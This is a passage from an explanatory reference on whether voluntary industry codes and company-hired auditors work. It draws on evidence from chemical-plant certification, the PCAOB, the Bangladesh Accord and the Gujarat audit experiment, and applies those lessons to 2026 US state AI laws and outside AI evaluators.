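| Non-member's plant | 50,000 | 40,000 | −10,000 | −20 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of certification's effect is a 20,000-pound reduction if we count pounds but zero if we count percentages, because the member's plant had more to cut. Percentages are probably the fairer measure, since members' plants really did emit more and emissions were falling everywhere. With fuller controls, Vidovic and colleagues found no average effect in percentages and only a weak effect in pounds, which disappeared in some versions of the calculation. They did find a hint of improvement among members in 2009 and 2010.

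The final version, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several assumptions about how firms chose to join.

The later versions of the emissions study don't support a conclusion that Li and colleagues reached in their 2014 conference paper. They reported that the study had found a decline, and concluded that certification could repair the failing parts of a programme, such as pollution, even if it added nothing where the programme already did well, such as safety. That was a sensible reading of the evidence they had.

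### What certification did to accidents

Using the equation given earlier in this reference, Li and colleagues estimated that certification led to 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants each year, with a standard error of 0.27. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.44 fewer accidents to 0.62 more. Members' plants had 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so certification could have halved accidents and the study might well have missed it.

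Members' plants had 32 serious accidents in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after it began, too few to estimate certification's effect precisely. Li and colleagues found a significant improvement in one year, 2009, when members had no accidents, but members had also had none in 2004, before anyone had to be certified.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, revised the study using a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and again found no significant effect. In an appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) used instrumental variables to check the result on the original sample. They estimated an effect of 4.3 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 11.4. This estimate is too imprecise to be very informative, because there is ordinarily fewer than one accident per 100 plants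 a year.

The appendix also has a little evidence in favour of certification. Compared with similar plants outside the programme, members seem to have had slightly more accidents before 2005 and fewer afterwards. The earlier difference isn't statistically significant, and the later one is significant only by a lenient test, so I don't put much weight on this evidence. The accident studies mostly leave the question open. The emissions studies are more informative because they have a measurement for every plant every year.

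### Why certification may have changed so little

The simplest explanation is that the auditors were still applying a process standard. They certified management systems rather than emissions. A company had to show progress towards better performance, but the standard didn't specify how much.

Another explanation is that failing an audit had few consequences, since the association had expelled nobody when Li and colleagues wrote in 2014. Certification may have raised p, the chance that someone finds a breach, while S, the penalty, stayed small. The published studies can't show whether this happened, because they don't include the auditors' findings.

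Plants outside the programme had also changed, because by 2002 the law required most of what the code had originally required of members. If members and non-members improve equally, a difference-in-differences comparison will show no effect. In that case, certification added little beyond the law, but members may still have been much cleaner than in 1988.

The studies could also have missed a real effect. Members knew from June 2002 that audits were coming, and any that improved in 2003 or 2004 would have made the "before" period look better. Li and colleagues also excluded firms that left the association between 2001 and 2005. If some of these left because they expected to fail an audit, certification improved the membership in a way the study couldn't detect. People living near those firms' plants wouldn't have benefited, though, because the plants would have gone on polluting outside the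 programme.

### The reply from ISO 14001

Defenders of certification can point to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside auditors. Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic studies of it. The two studies used different methods to compare certified plants with others over time, and both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more. These findings suggest that audits can make firms keep their commitments even when the public never sees the audit results.

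These results are a serious challenge to the sceptics, because the association modelled its own certification on ISO 14001. They would be hard to explain if certifying a management system never affected emissions.

Other research on ISO 14001 is less encouraging. King and two colleagues found in 2005 that certification was a sign to outsiders that a firm was trying to improve its management system, but wasn't associated with lower emissions. Vidovic and colleagues point out serious flaws in several earlier studies that had reported large benefits. One surveyed only certified firms, so it had no comparison group. Two others relied on questionnaires probably answered by the managers who had decided whether to seek the certificate.

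I suspect that much of the difference comes from who gets certified. Plants usually choose ISO 14001, while Responsible Care required every member to be certified. A manager who seeks a certificate may already want to cut pollution or have customers who insist on it. Toffel also found that early adopters did better than later ones, which fits this explanation. Potoski, Prakash and Toffel tried to correct for such differences, but no correction can fully account for a manager's intentions. If this is right, certification helps firms that have a reason to want it much more than firms that accept it as a condition of membership.

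Research on other voluntary environmental programmes is just as divided. The US Environmental Protection Agency launched one called 33/50 in 1991 to reduce toxic releases. Some researchers credited it with large reductions, while others found that it made no difference. They disagree partly about how much emissions would have fallen without the programme.

A certificate can also be useful without changing the firm that holds it. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, studied a Mexican programme in which plants could apply for a "clean industry" certificate. Plants that could comply more cheaply were more likely to apply. The authorities seem to have targeted their inspections better by using the certificates. But this benefit depends on the government having inspectors to send to plants without certificates.

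### What would settle the matter

The first round of certification would have been a good opportunity for an experiment. Members had three years to get certified, so the association could have drawn lots to decide which companies went first. The early and late groups would then have differed only by chance, and researchers wouldn't have needed to guess why firms joined. They could also have measured emissions themselves instead of relying on the plants' reports.

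A second lottery could test whether the penalty matters. Half the companies would have failed audits published and eventually be expelled, while the other half would receive only a private report. If emissions fell only in the first group, Responsible Care's weakness was its lack of a penalty. If they fell in neither group, the standard was probably too weak, or the auditors weren't finding the faults.

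An experiment of this kind couldn't use serious accidents as its measure. Suppose certification halves them, from 0.8 to 0.4 per 100 plants a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.008 + 0.004) / (0.008 − 0.004)² ≈ 5,900 plant-years.

Li and colleagues' original sample included 445 plants owned by members. If these were split into two equal groups, it would take about 26 years to collect enough data, and the late group would have to wait that long for its first audit. Researchers would do better to count leaks, small fires and near misses, which are much more common, though they would have to check that certified plants hadn't simply become better at reporting them.

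Even without an experiment, the association could help by releasing its audit results, which would show whether auditors found faults and whether companies fixed them. But it refused to give Li and colleagues its membership records for 2002 to 2004, despite repeated calls and emails, so they had to assume that any firm listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

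## The view that codes hold only when law stands behind them

Members of Responsible Care risked little by failing an audit. The third camp would still let firms write the rules and run such a programme, but would make violations punishable by a regulator, by a court or under a contract.

### A ladder of sanctions

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an early version of this idea. Each company would write rules to suit its own business, the government would approve them, and breaking them would then be an offence. *Regulatory Theory*, a later survey of the field, notes that the proposal gave businesses a significant role but kept the state at the centre of monitoring and enforcement.

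In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres set out how the state should use its power. They arrange sanctions in a pyramid. The best-known version rises from persuasion through warning letters, civil fines and criminal penalties to the loss of the firm's licence. An inspector starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm resists and comes back down once it complies. Game theorists call this tit for tat, and *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* stresses that it involves forgiveness as well as retaliation.

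The condition L < p × S + R shows why the top of the pyramid matters even if inspectors rarely use it. Suppose keeping a limit costs a firm 50 a year (L), an inspector has an even chance of catching a breach (p), and the firm gains 10 from protecting the industry's reputation (R). The fine, S, is 10 for the first breach the inspector finds, 40 for the second and 200 for the third. p × S + R is then 15, 30 and 110, and only the last is more than 50. A short-sighted firm breaks the limit until an inspector has caught it twice, then stops. A firm that looks ahead may stop sooner. If the regulator can't fine more than 40, neither firm has a financial reason to stop.

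Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, explains that the milder methods are also cheaper, and that firms cooperate at the bottom of the pyramid because they know harsher methods lie higher up. He argues that a third party, such as a union or a campaign group, must also take part, or "money power" will capture the regulator. People who adopt the pyramid sometimes forget this condition.

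The theory also depends on firms believing that the regulator will use its top sanction. A regulator may hesitate to close a company that a whole region depends on, and the company may know it. The US nuclear regulator did close the Peach Bottom plant, and its owner replaced its top managers only after that.

### Plants that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested part of the theory on American industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to self-regulation. Such a commitment can be an empty gesture, so they used the plants' records to find out when it led to better compliance and how that depended on regulators' behavior.

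Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

The third camp would predict the finding on surveillance, since inspections raise the chance of discovery. The finding on threats fits less well, because in the simple condition a bigger penalty can only help. Short and Toffel think that managers who choose self-regulation freely are more likely to feel bound by it, while a manager who signs under threat may mostly want the regulator to go away. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten plants they already distrust, some of which would have done badly anyway.

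Neither explanation implies that firms behave well without law. The Clean Air Act applied to every plant in the sample, including those that nobody had threatened, so the study compares only different ways of using legal power. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

The same two researchers had earlier studied a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), plants that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then watched them less. But the evidence was strong only for plants with clean records, which is a further problem for anyone who hopes a code will reform the worst firms.

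The two studies together suggest how a good programme could undermine itself. Inspectors have limited time, so it makes sense for them to visit a plant less often once it polices itself well. But if the plant kept its promise partly because it was closely watched, its compliance may slip as visits become rarer.

### Accountants before and after Enron

American accountants tried both systems. From the late 1970s, the big firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another's work every three years. In December 2001 Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts, went bankrupt. The next month its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte & Touche, had reviewed Andersen's work and found its quality controls sound.

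In 2002, after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress stopped relying on peer review for audit firms and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them (Dnews, *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens*, 2026). Private firms still do the audits, and the companies they audit still pay them. Because it added public inspection to a private system, the PCAOB is a useful precedent for any industry that relies on hired auditors.

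The board must inspect a firm every year if the firm audits at least 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors select some of the firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion. The board must publish a report on each inspection, a duty that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) describes as unique among US regulators that carry out inspections.

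There is reasonable evidence that the inspections improved audits. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the board, but some governments, including China's, wouldn't let the board's inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, and Lamoreaux had to rely on statistical controls to account for those differences.

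Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising earnings news after a company's auditor came under the inspection regime. Investors seem to have found the accounts more believable, though this doesn't prove that the accounts had become more accurate.

### The accounting board in 2026

The board's recent history is less encouraging. It inspects 64 audits a year at each of the four largest firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. In the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 26 per cent of these audits had serious deficiencies. The share fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then 5 in three successive years.

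Auditors may have improved, but CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, and that luck in the choice of audits would produce a fall as large as the latest one only about once in 14,000 times. The board published no staff study of the reasons for this fall, although it published one when the rate fell the year before.

The reports also came out months later than the previous year's, and the one on Ernst & Young is dated two months after those on KPMG and Deloitte. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report and then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board. According to the blog, the board or, less probably, the SEC may have removed findings the inspectors had proposed, but this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret. An audit committee could ask its own auditor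 for the draft, and Congress could probably demand it.

The board's limited independence makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. The SEC appoints and removes its members and approves its budget, as Ho explains in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates*. In 2025 the SEC's new chairman forced out the head of the board, and the SEC later replaced every member but one. The new head, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent four decades at Ernst & Young, though the board's ethics rules may have kept him out of decisions about his old firm.

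The SEC also approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4 per cent. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the budget a first step in returning the board to its core mission. But inspections are that mission, and Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* reports that the inspections division's budget was cut by $6 million and the enforcement division's by $4 million.

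Logothetis also wants to change what inspectors look at. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, reports that inspectors will spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the rule the plan depends on. There are good arguments for the plan, since a sound system improves thousands of audits and inspectors can read only a few files. But it moves the board from checking audits towards checking procedures, and certifying procedures seems to have done little to reduce the chemical industry's emissions.

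In August the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Investors are the third party that Braithwaite would want involved. The board hasn't abandoned enforcement. In November it announced five specialised units, which Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) describe in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*.

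In 2025 the House passed a bill to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision, so the statute of 2002 still stands. A government can weaken a backstop considerably without repealing anything, by changing its leadership and budget.

### A contract instead of a statute: Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Bangladesh had building laws, but its government enforced them badly. To make up for this, clothing brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh three weeks after the collapse. More than 200 brands eventually joined the five-year contract, which covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers.

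The programme's engineers inspected each factory, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to make sure owners could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any owner who refused to make them. For a factory that sells almost everything to foreign brands, losing those buyers is nearly as damaging as losing its licence.

The contract bound the brands too. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this right against two brands they accused of failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. A trade association that depends on its members' fees would have been unlikely to bring such a case.

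By the time the programme handed over its work in 2020, it reported that factories had completed more than 90 per cent of the repairs identified in the first inspections. That is a far better record than most voluntary codes have, and the repairs were physical changes, such as fire doors and stronger columns, that an engineer can inspect.

It is less clear that the binding contract was the reason. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, did not want arbitration with unions and set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It gave unions no comparable power over the brands, yet it also reported that about nine-tenths of repairs were complete when it closed in 2018. Both programmes cut off factories that refused to repair, and that threat may have mattered more than the threat of arbitration against the brands. But the contract also put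 pressure on the Alliance, because many factories supplied members of both programmes and the Alliance's companies knew that journalists would compare the two.

The contract had bypassed the Bangladeshi state but was still vulnerable to it. The government and factory owners wanted the foreign inspectors to leave, and a case in the High Court threatened to close their office. In June 2020 a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Brands, unions and factory owners share the seats on its board, so owners, who had no vote in the original programme, gained a say over the people who inspect them. The unions feared that standards would slip, and in 2021 they won a new agreement, the International Accord, which keeps the brands legally bound while the council inspects the factories.

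### Slow laws and hidden faults

Critics of compulsion say laws come too late. Congress acted within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, which is quick for a legislature, but investors had already lost their money. The Bangladesh contract took three weeks, but it also followed a disaster. Self-regulation doesn't always come sooner, since the nuclear utilities and the chemical companies also wrote their codes after accidents.

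Regulatory capture is a more serious objection, as the accounting board shows. But a captured regulator mostly leaves a programme where it would be with no regulator, unless the public still trusts inspections that have become a formality.

Compulsion can also make firms hide their faults. If a company expects a fine for every problem it reports, its engineers will learn not to write problems down. A manager who cares only about money will conceal a fault when

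q × C < D

where D is the cost of reporting it, q is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and C is the penalty if they do. With a reporting cost of $1 million and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment has to be above $5 million before honesty pays.

A legislator can respond by raising C or by lowering D. The Environmental Protection Agency's policy on self-policing lowered D by reducing fines for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. Nuclear plants can be frank with INPO because only the government punishes them, though the regulator's staff didn't always read what INPO had found.

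### The law behind AI companies' promises

The White House Accord of September 2026 has no legal force. It mentions only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that month, but Congress hadn't passed any by early December. Most of the American law behind the companies' promises therefore comes from the states.

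| Measure | Main duties | Compliance audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Assess and disclose risks, report incidents | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
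| Federal FRONTIER Act | Manage and disclose risks, report incidents | Independent audits | A bill |

Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had not acted because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

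The audit duty applies to developers of frontier models that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party once a year to report whether the company complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks and to recommend improvements (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In late November, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed the law among those due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

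This resembles Braithwaite's 1982 proposal, because a company writes its own framework and the state now checks whether the company follows it. But Braithwaite wanted the government to approve the rules first. Without that approval, a company can make its audits easier to pass by promising less.

The penalties are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that has to be audited, $3 million is about two days' revenue. If holding back a model would cost $50 million in sales, a fine of that size alone wouldn't make it worthwhile, even if the fine were certain. But fines for several violations would add up, and a public finding might bring lawsuits or drive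 away customers, which could hurt much more than the fine.

The European Union's AI Act allows heavier fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, 200 times the highest Illinois fine for a single violation. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

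California's legislature considered two bills on the independent checking of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring report that state laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. This could matter beyond California, since Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028 and almost nobody has done this work before. Validation makes it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor, but it doesn't require companies to be audited.

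### Whether these laws will last

Colorado shows that a state can retreat from a law before it takes effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) calls the state's 2024 AI Act "a statute that will never take effect". The act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to run a risk-management programme and assess the AI's impact every year. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a narrower replacement that dropped both duties.

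The federal government has tried to stop other states as well. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that a president can't cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

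Congress can override them, though, and the FRONTIER Act might have done so. The bill, which two Republicans and a Democrat promoted in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would set national standards for audits and incident reports but would also stop states from adding new duties in those areas. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

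The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Illinois could then probably keep its audits if they proved stricter than the federal requirements. Trahan hadn't published the full text by the end of November.

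Her party won both houses of Congress that month and takes control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that voters seem to want action on AI but that the form it will take is unclear. Any bill also needs either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The Democrats' majorities, 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, fall short of two-thirds.

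## Whether an auditor hired by the company tells the truth

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI companies to have a yearly audit, but each company will hire its own auditor. In most audits, the firm likewise picks and pays its auditor, and can choose another the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that audited firms hired their auditors directly in every market they knew of.

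An auditor hired by the company it audits can become lenient even if no one offers a bribe. Firms avoid auditors known to be strict and look for more lenient ones. Price competition makes this worse, because an auditor who already knows what the report will conclude can skip the measurements and charge less than an honest rival. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try.

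However, a good reputation is worth money to an auditor, since a certificate from a firm known for leniency shouldn't impress anyone. Reputation helps only if readers of the certificates can tell good auditors from bad ones, which is often hard. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

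### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, a state in western India, has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

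The rules for auditors were strict on paper. The four members of each audit team needed, between them, degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could stay with the same plant for at most three consecutive years. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

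Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that later stayed in the old system paid about 24,000 on average. But taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

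In 2009 the researchers and the regulator began a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
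- Staff from engineering colleges made backchecks, which are unannounced second measurements, on a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each audit independently has only a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who fakes ten audits still has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that someone will recheck at least one of them.

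Near the end, the colleges also backchecked plants in the old system without warning their auditors. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported nearly 85 per cent, so the auditors had falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The auditors made false readings less conspicuous by often reporting them just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

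Part of this gap could have arisen without false reporting, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day. But plants in the new system also knew their audit dates, and their auditors reported far fewer readings just below the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) reported more pollution at plants in the new system than in the old one. So the new rules didn't just attract more honest auditors. This also counts against the view that incentives can't change an auditor's bias. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 per cent of the particle readings just under the limit, where the backchecks found only 14 per cent.

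### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, the standard deviation for one common measure of organic waste in water was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a typical plant could have improved that much and still been far over the limit.

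Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened or imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up fewer than 10 per cent of its responses to plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent for plants more than ten times over. In the condition L < p × S + R from the start of this reference, honest audits raised p, the chance of discovery, for every plant in the new system, but S, the penalty, was large only for the dirtiest plants.

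The size of the fall depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They thought the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive.

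### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant in the new system got all the parts together, so the experiment can't show which of them made auditors honest. The accuracy bonus may have helped, because the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when it began. Backchecks may also have had a separate effect. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they thought they might be checked there too.

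Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. An audit firm that had been skipping the work would have had to spend an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit to do it properly, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and still skipped the work. Backchecks alone might also have failed, because plants could still have rewarded lenient auditors by rehiring them.

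The experiment would be hard to copy in a voluntary programme because the law required these audits. A plant that refused to submit one risked closure, and the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10 per cent of the plants in the year before. Under a voluntary code, a company that gets a strict auditor can leave. Even in Gujarat, about 30 per cent of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

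The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with auditors.

### India after the experiment

The regulator adopted much of the new system statewide in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong. Plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the experiment, adds that academic experts recheck the auditors' work. Neither account lists the accuracy bonus among the statewide rules, though it may have been one of the more effective parts of the experiment.

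J-PAL reports no measurement of whether auditors stayed honest once the scheme covered the whole state. This matters because a regulator running a permanent programme may be less careful than researchers running an experiment. 3ie attributes Gujarat's success in adopting the reform partly to unusual local conditions. The courts were already supervising pollution control, citizens were angry, and industry and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work.

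India's national government issued Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules assign auditors at random and bar anyone with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project from auditing it, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors grow lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients.

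### Who pays and who visits: factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 such audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories.

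Audits found 6.5 violations on average. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its sales agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, and 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more training courses found about one more violation, but a graduate degree made no clear difference.

Teams with experienced members reported more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 per cent more, possibly because most of the workers were women and spoke more openly to female auditors. The auditing firms whose managers Short and colleagues interviewed mostly chose teams by language and availability, so brands could probably get better audits just by asking who would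 be on the team.

Nobody re-inspected these factories to check the audits, so a lower count could mean that conditions had really improved, if factories started paying for their own audits at about the time they became safer. The auditing company said that brands decided who paid, regardless of a factory's record, which makes this less likely.

An effect of 8 per cent is small next to the false reporting in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but the choice of auditor may also explain the gap. The brand usually decided which factories to audit, so a factory that paid probably couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, as a plant in Gujarat could. If this is the explanation, taking away a firm's choice of auditor matters more than having someone else pay for the audit.

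### Two certificates before disasters

In September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Short and colleagues note that some were trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions that forbids such hazards.

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Its owner, the mining company Vale, had hired the German inspection firm TÜV SÜD, whose Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable about four months earlier.

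The certificates were badly wrong, but that alone doesn't prove the auditors lied. A factory can unlock its exits on the day of an inspection, and engineers can misjudge the strength of a dam. We also can't estimate from these cases how often certificates are wrong, because a false one usually attracts no attention until something burns or collapses. That is a good reason to recheck a random sample of certificates.

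### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

Most outsiders who test frontier AI models today are not auditors for hire. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that companies then fixed.

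Both bodies avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. Taxpayers fund the British institute. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits.

But the companies still decide who gets access. According to Brundage and colleagues, they usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. A company can't cut the British institute's budget, but it may be able to withhold its next model. For an evaluator that depends on early access, that threat could do much the same harm as the threat of losing a fee.

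The White House Accord asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. This looks closer to the old system in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR and the UK institute | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks? | The plant | A lottery | The AI company decides whom to admit | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Donors or taxpayers | Probably the AI company |
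| Who rechecks? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody regularly | Unclear |
| What does accuracy earn? | Perhaps fewer clients | Higher pay in the second year | A good reputation | Unclear |

Some companies have promised to let outsiders see more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning third parties who work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

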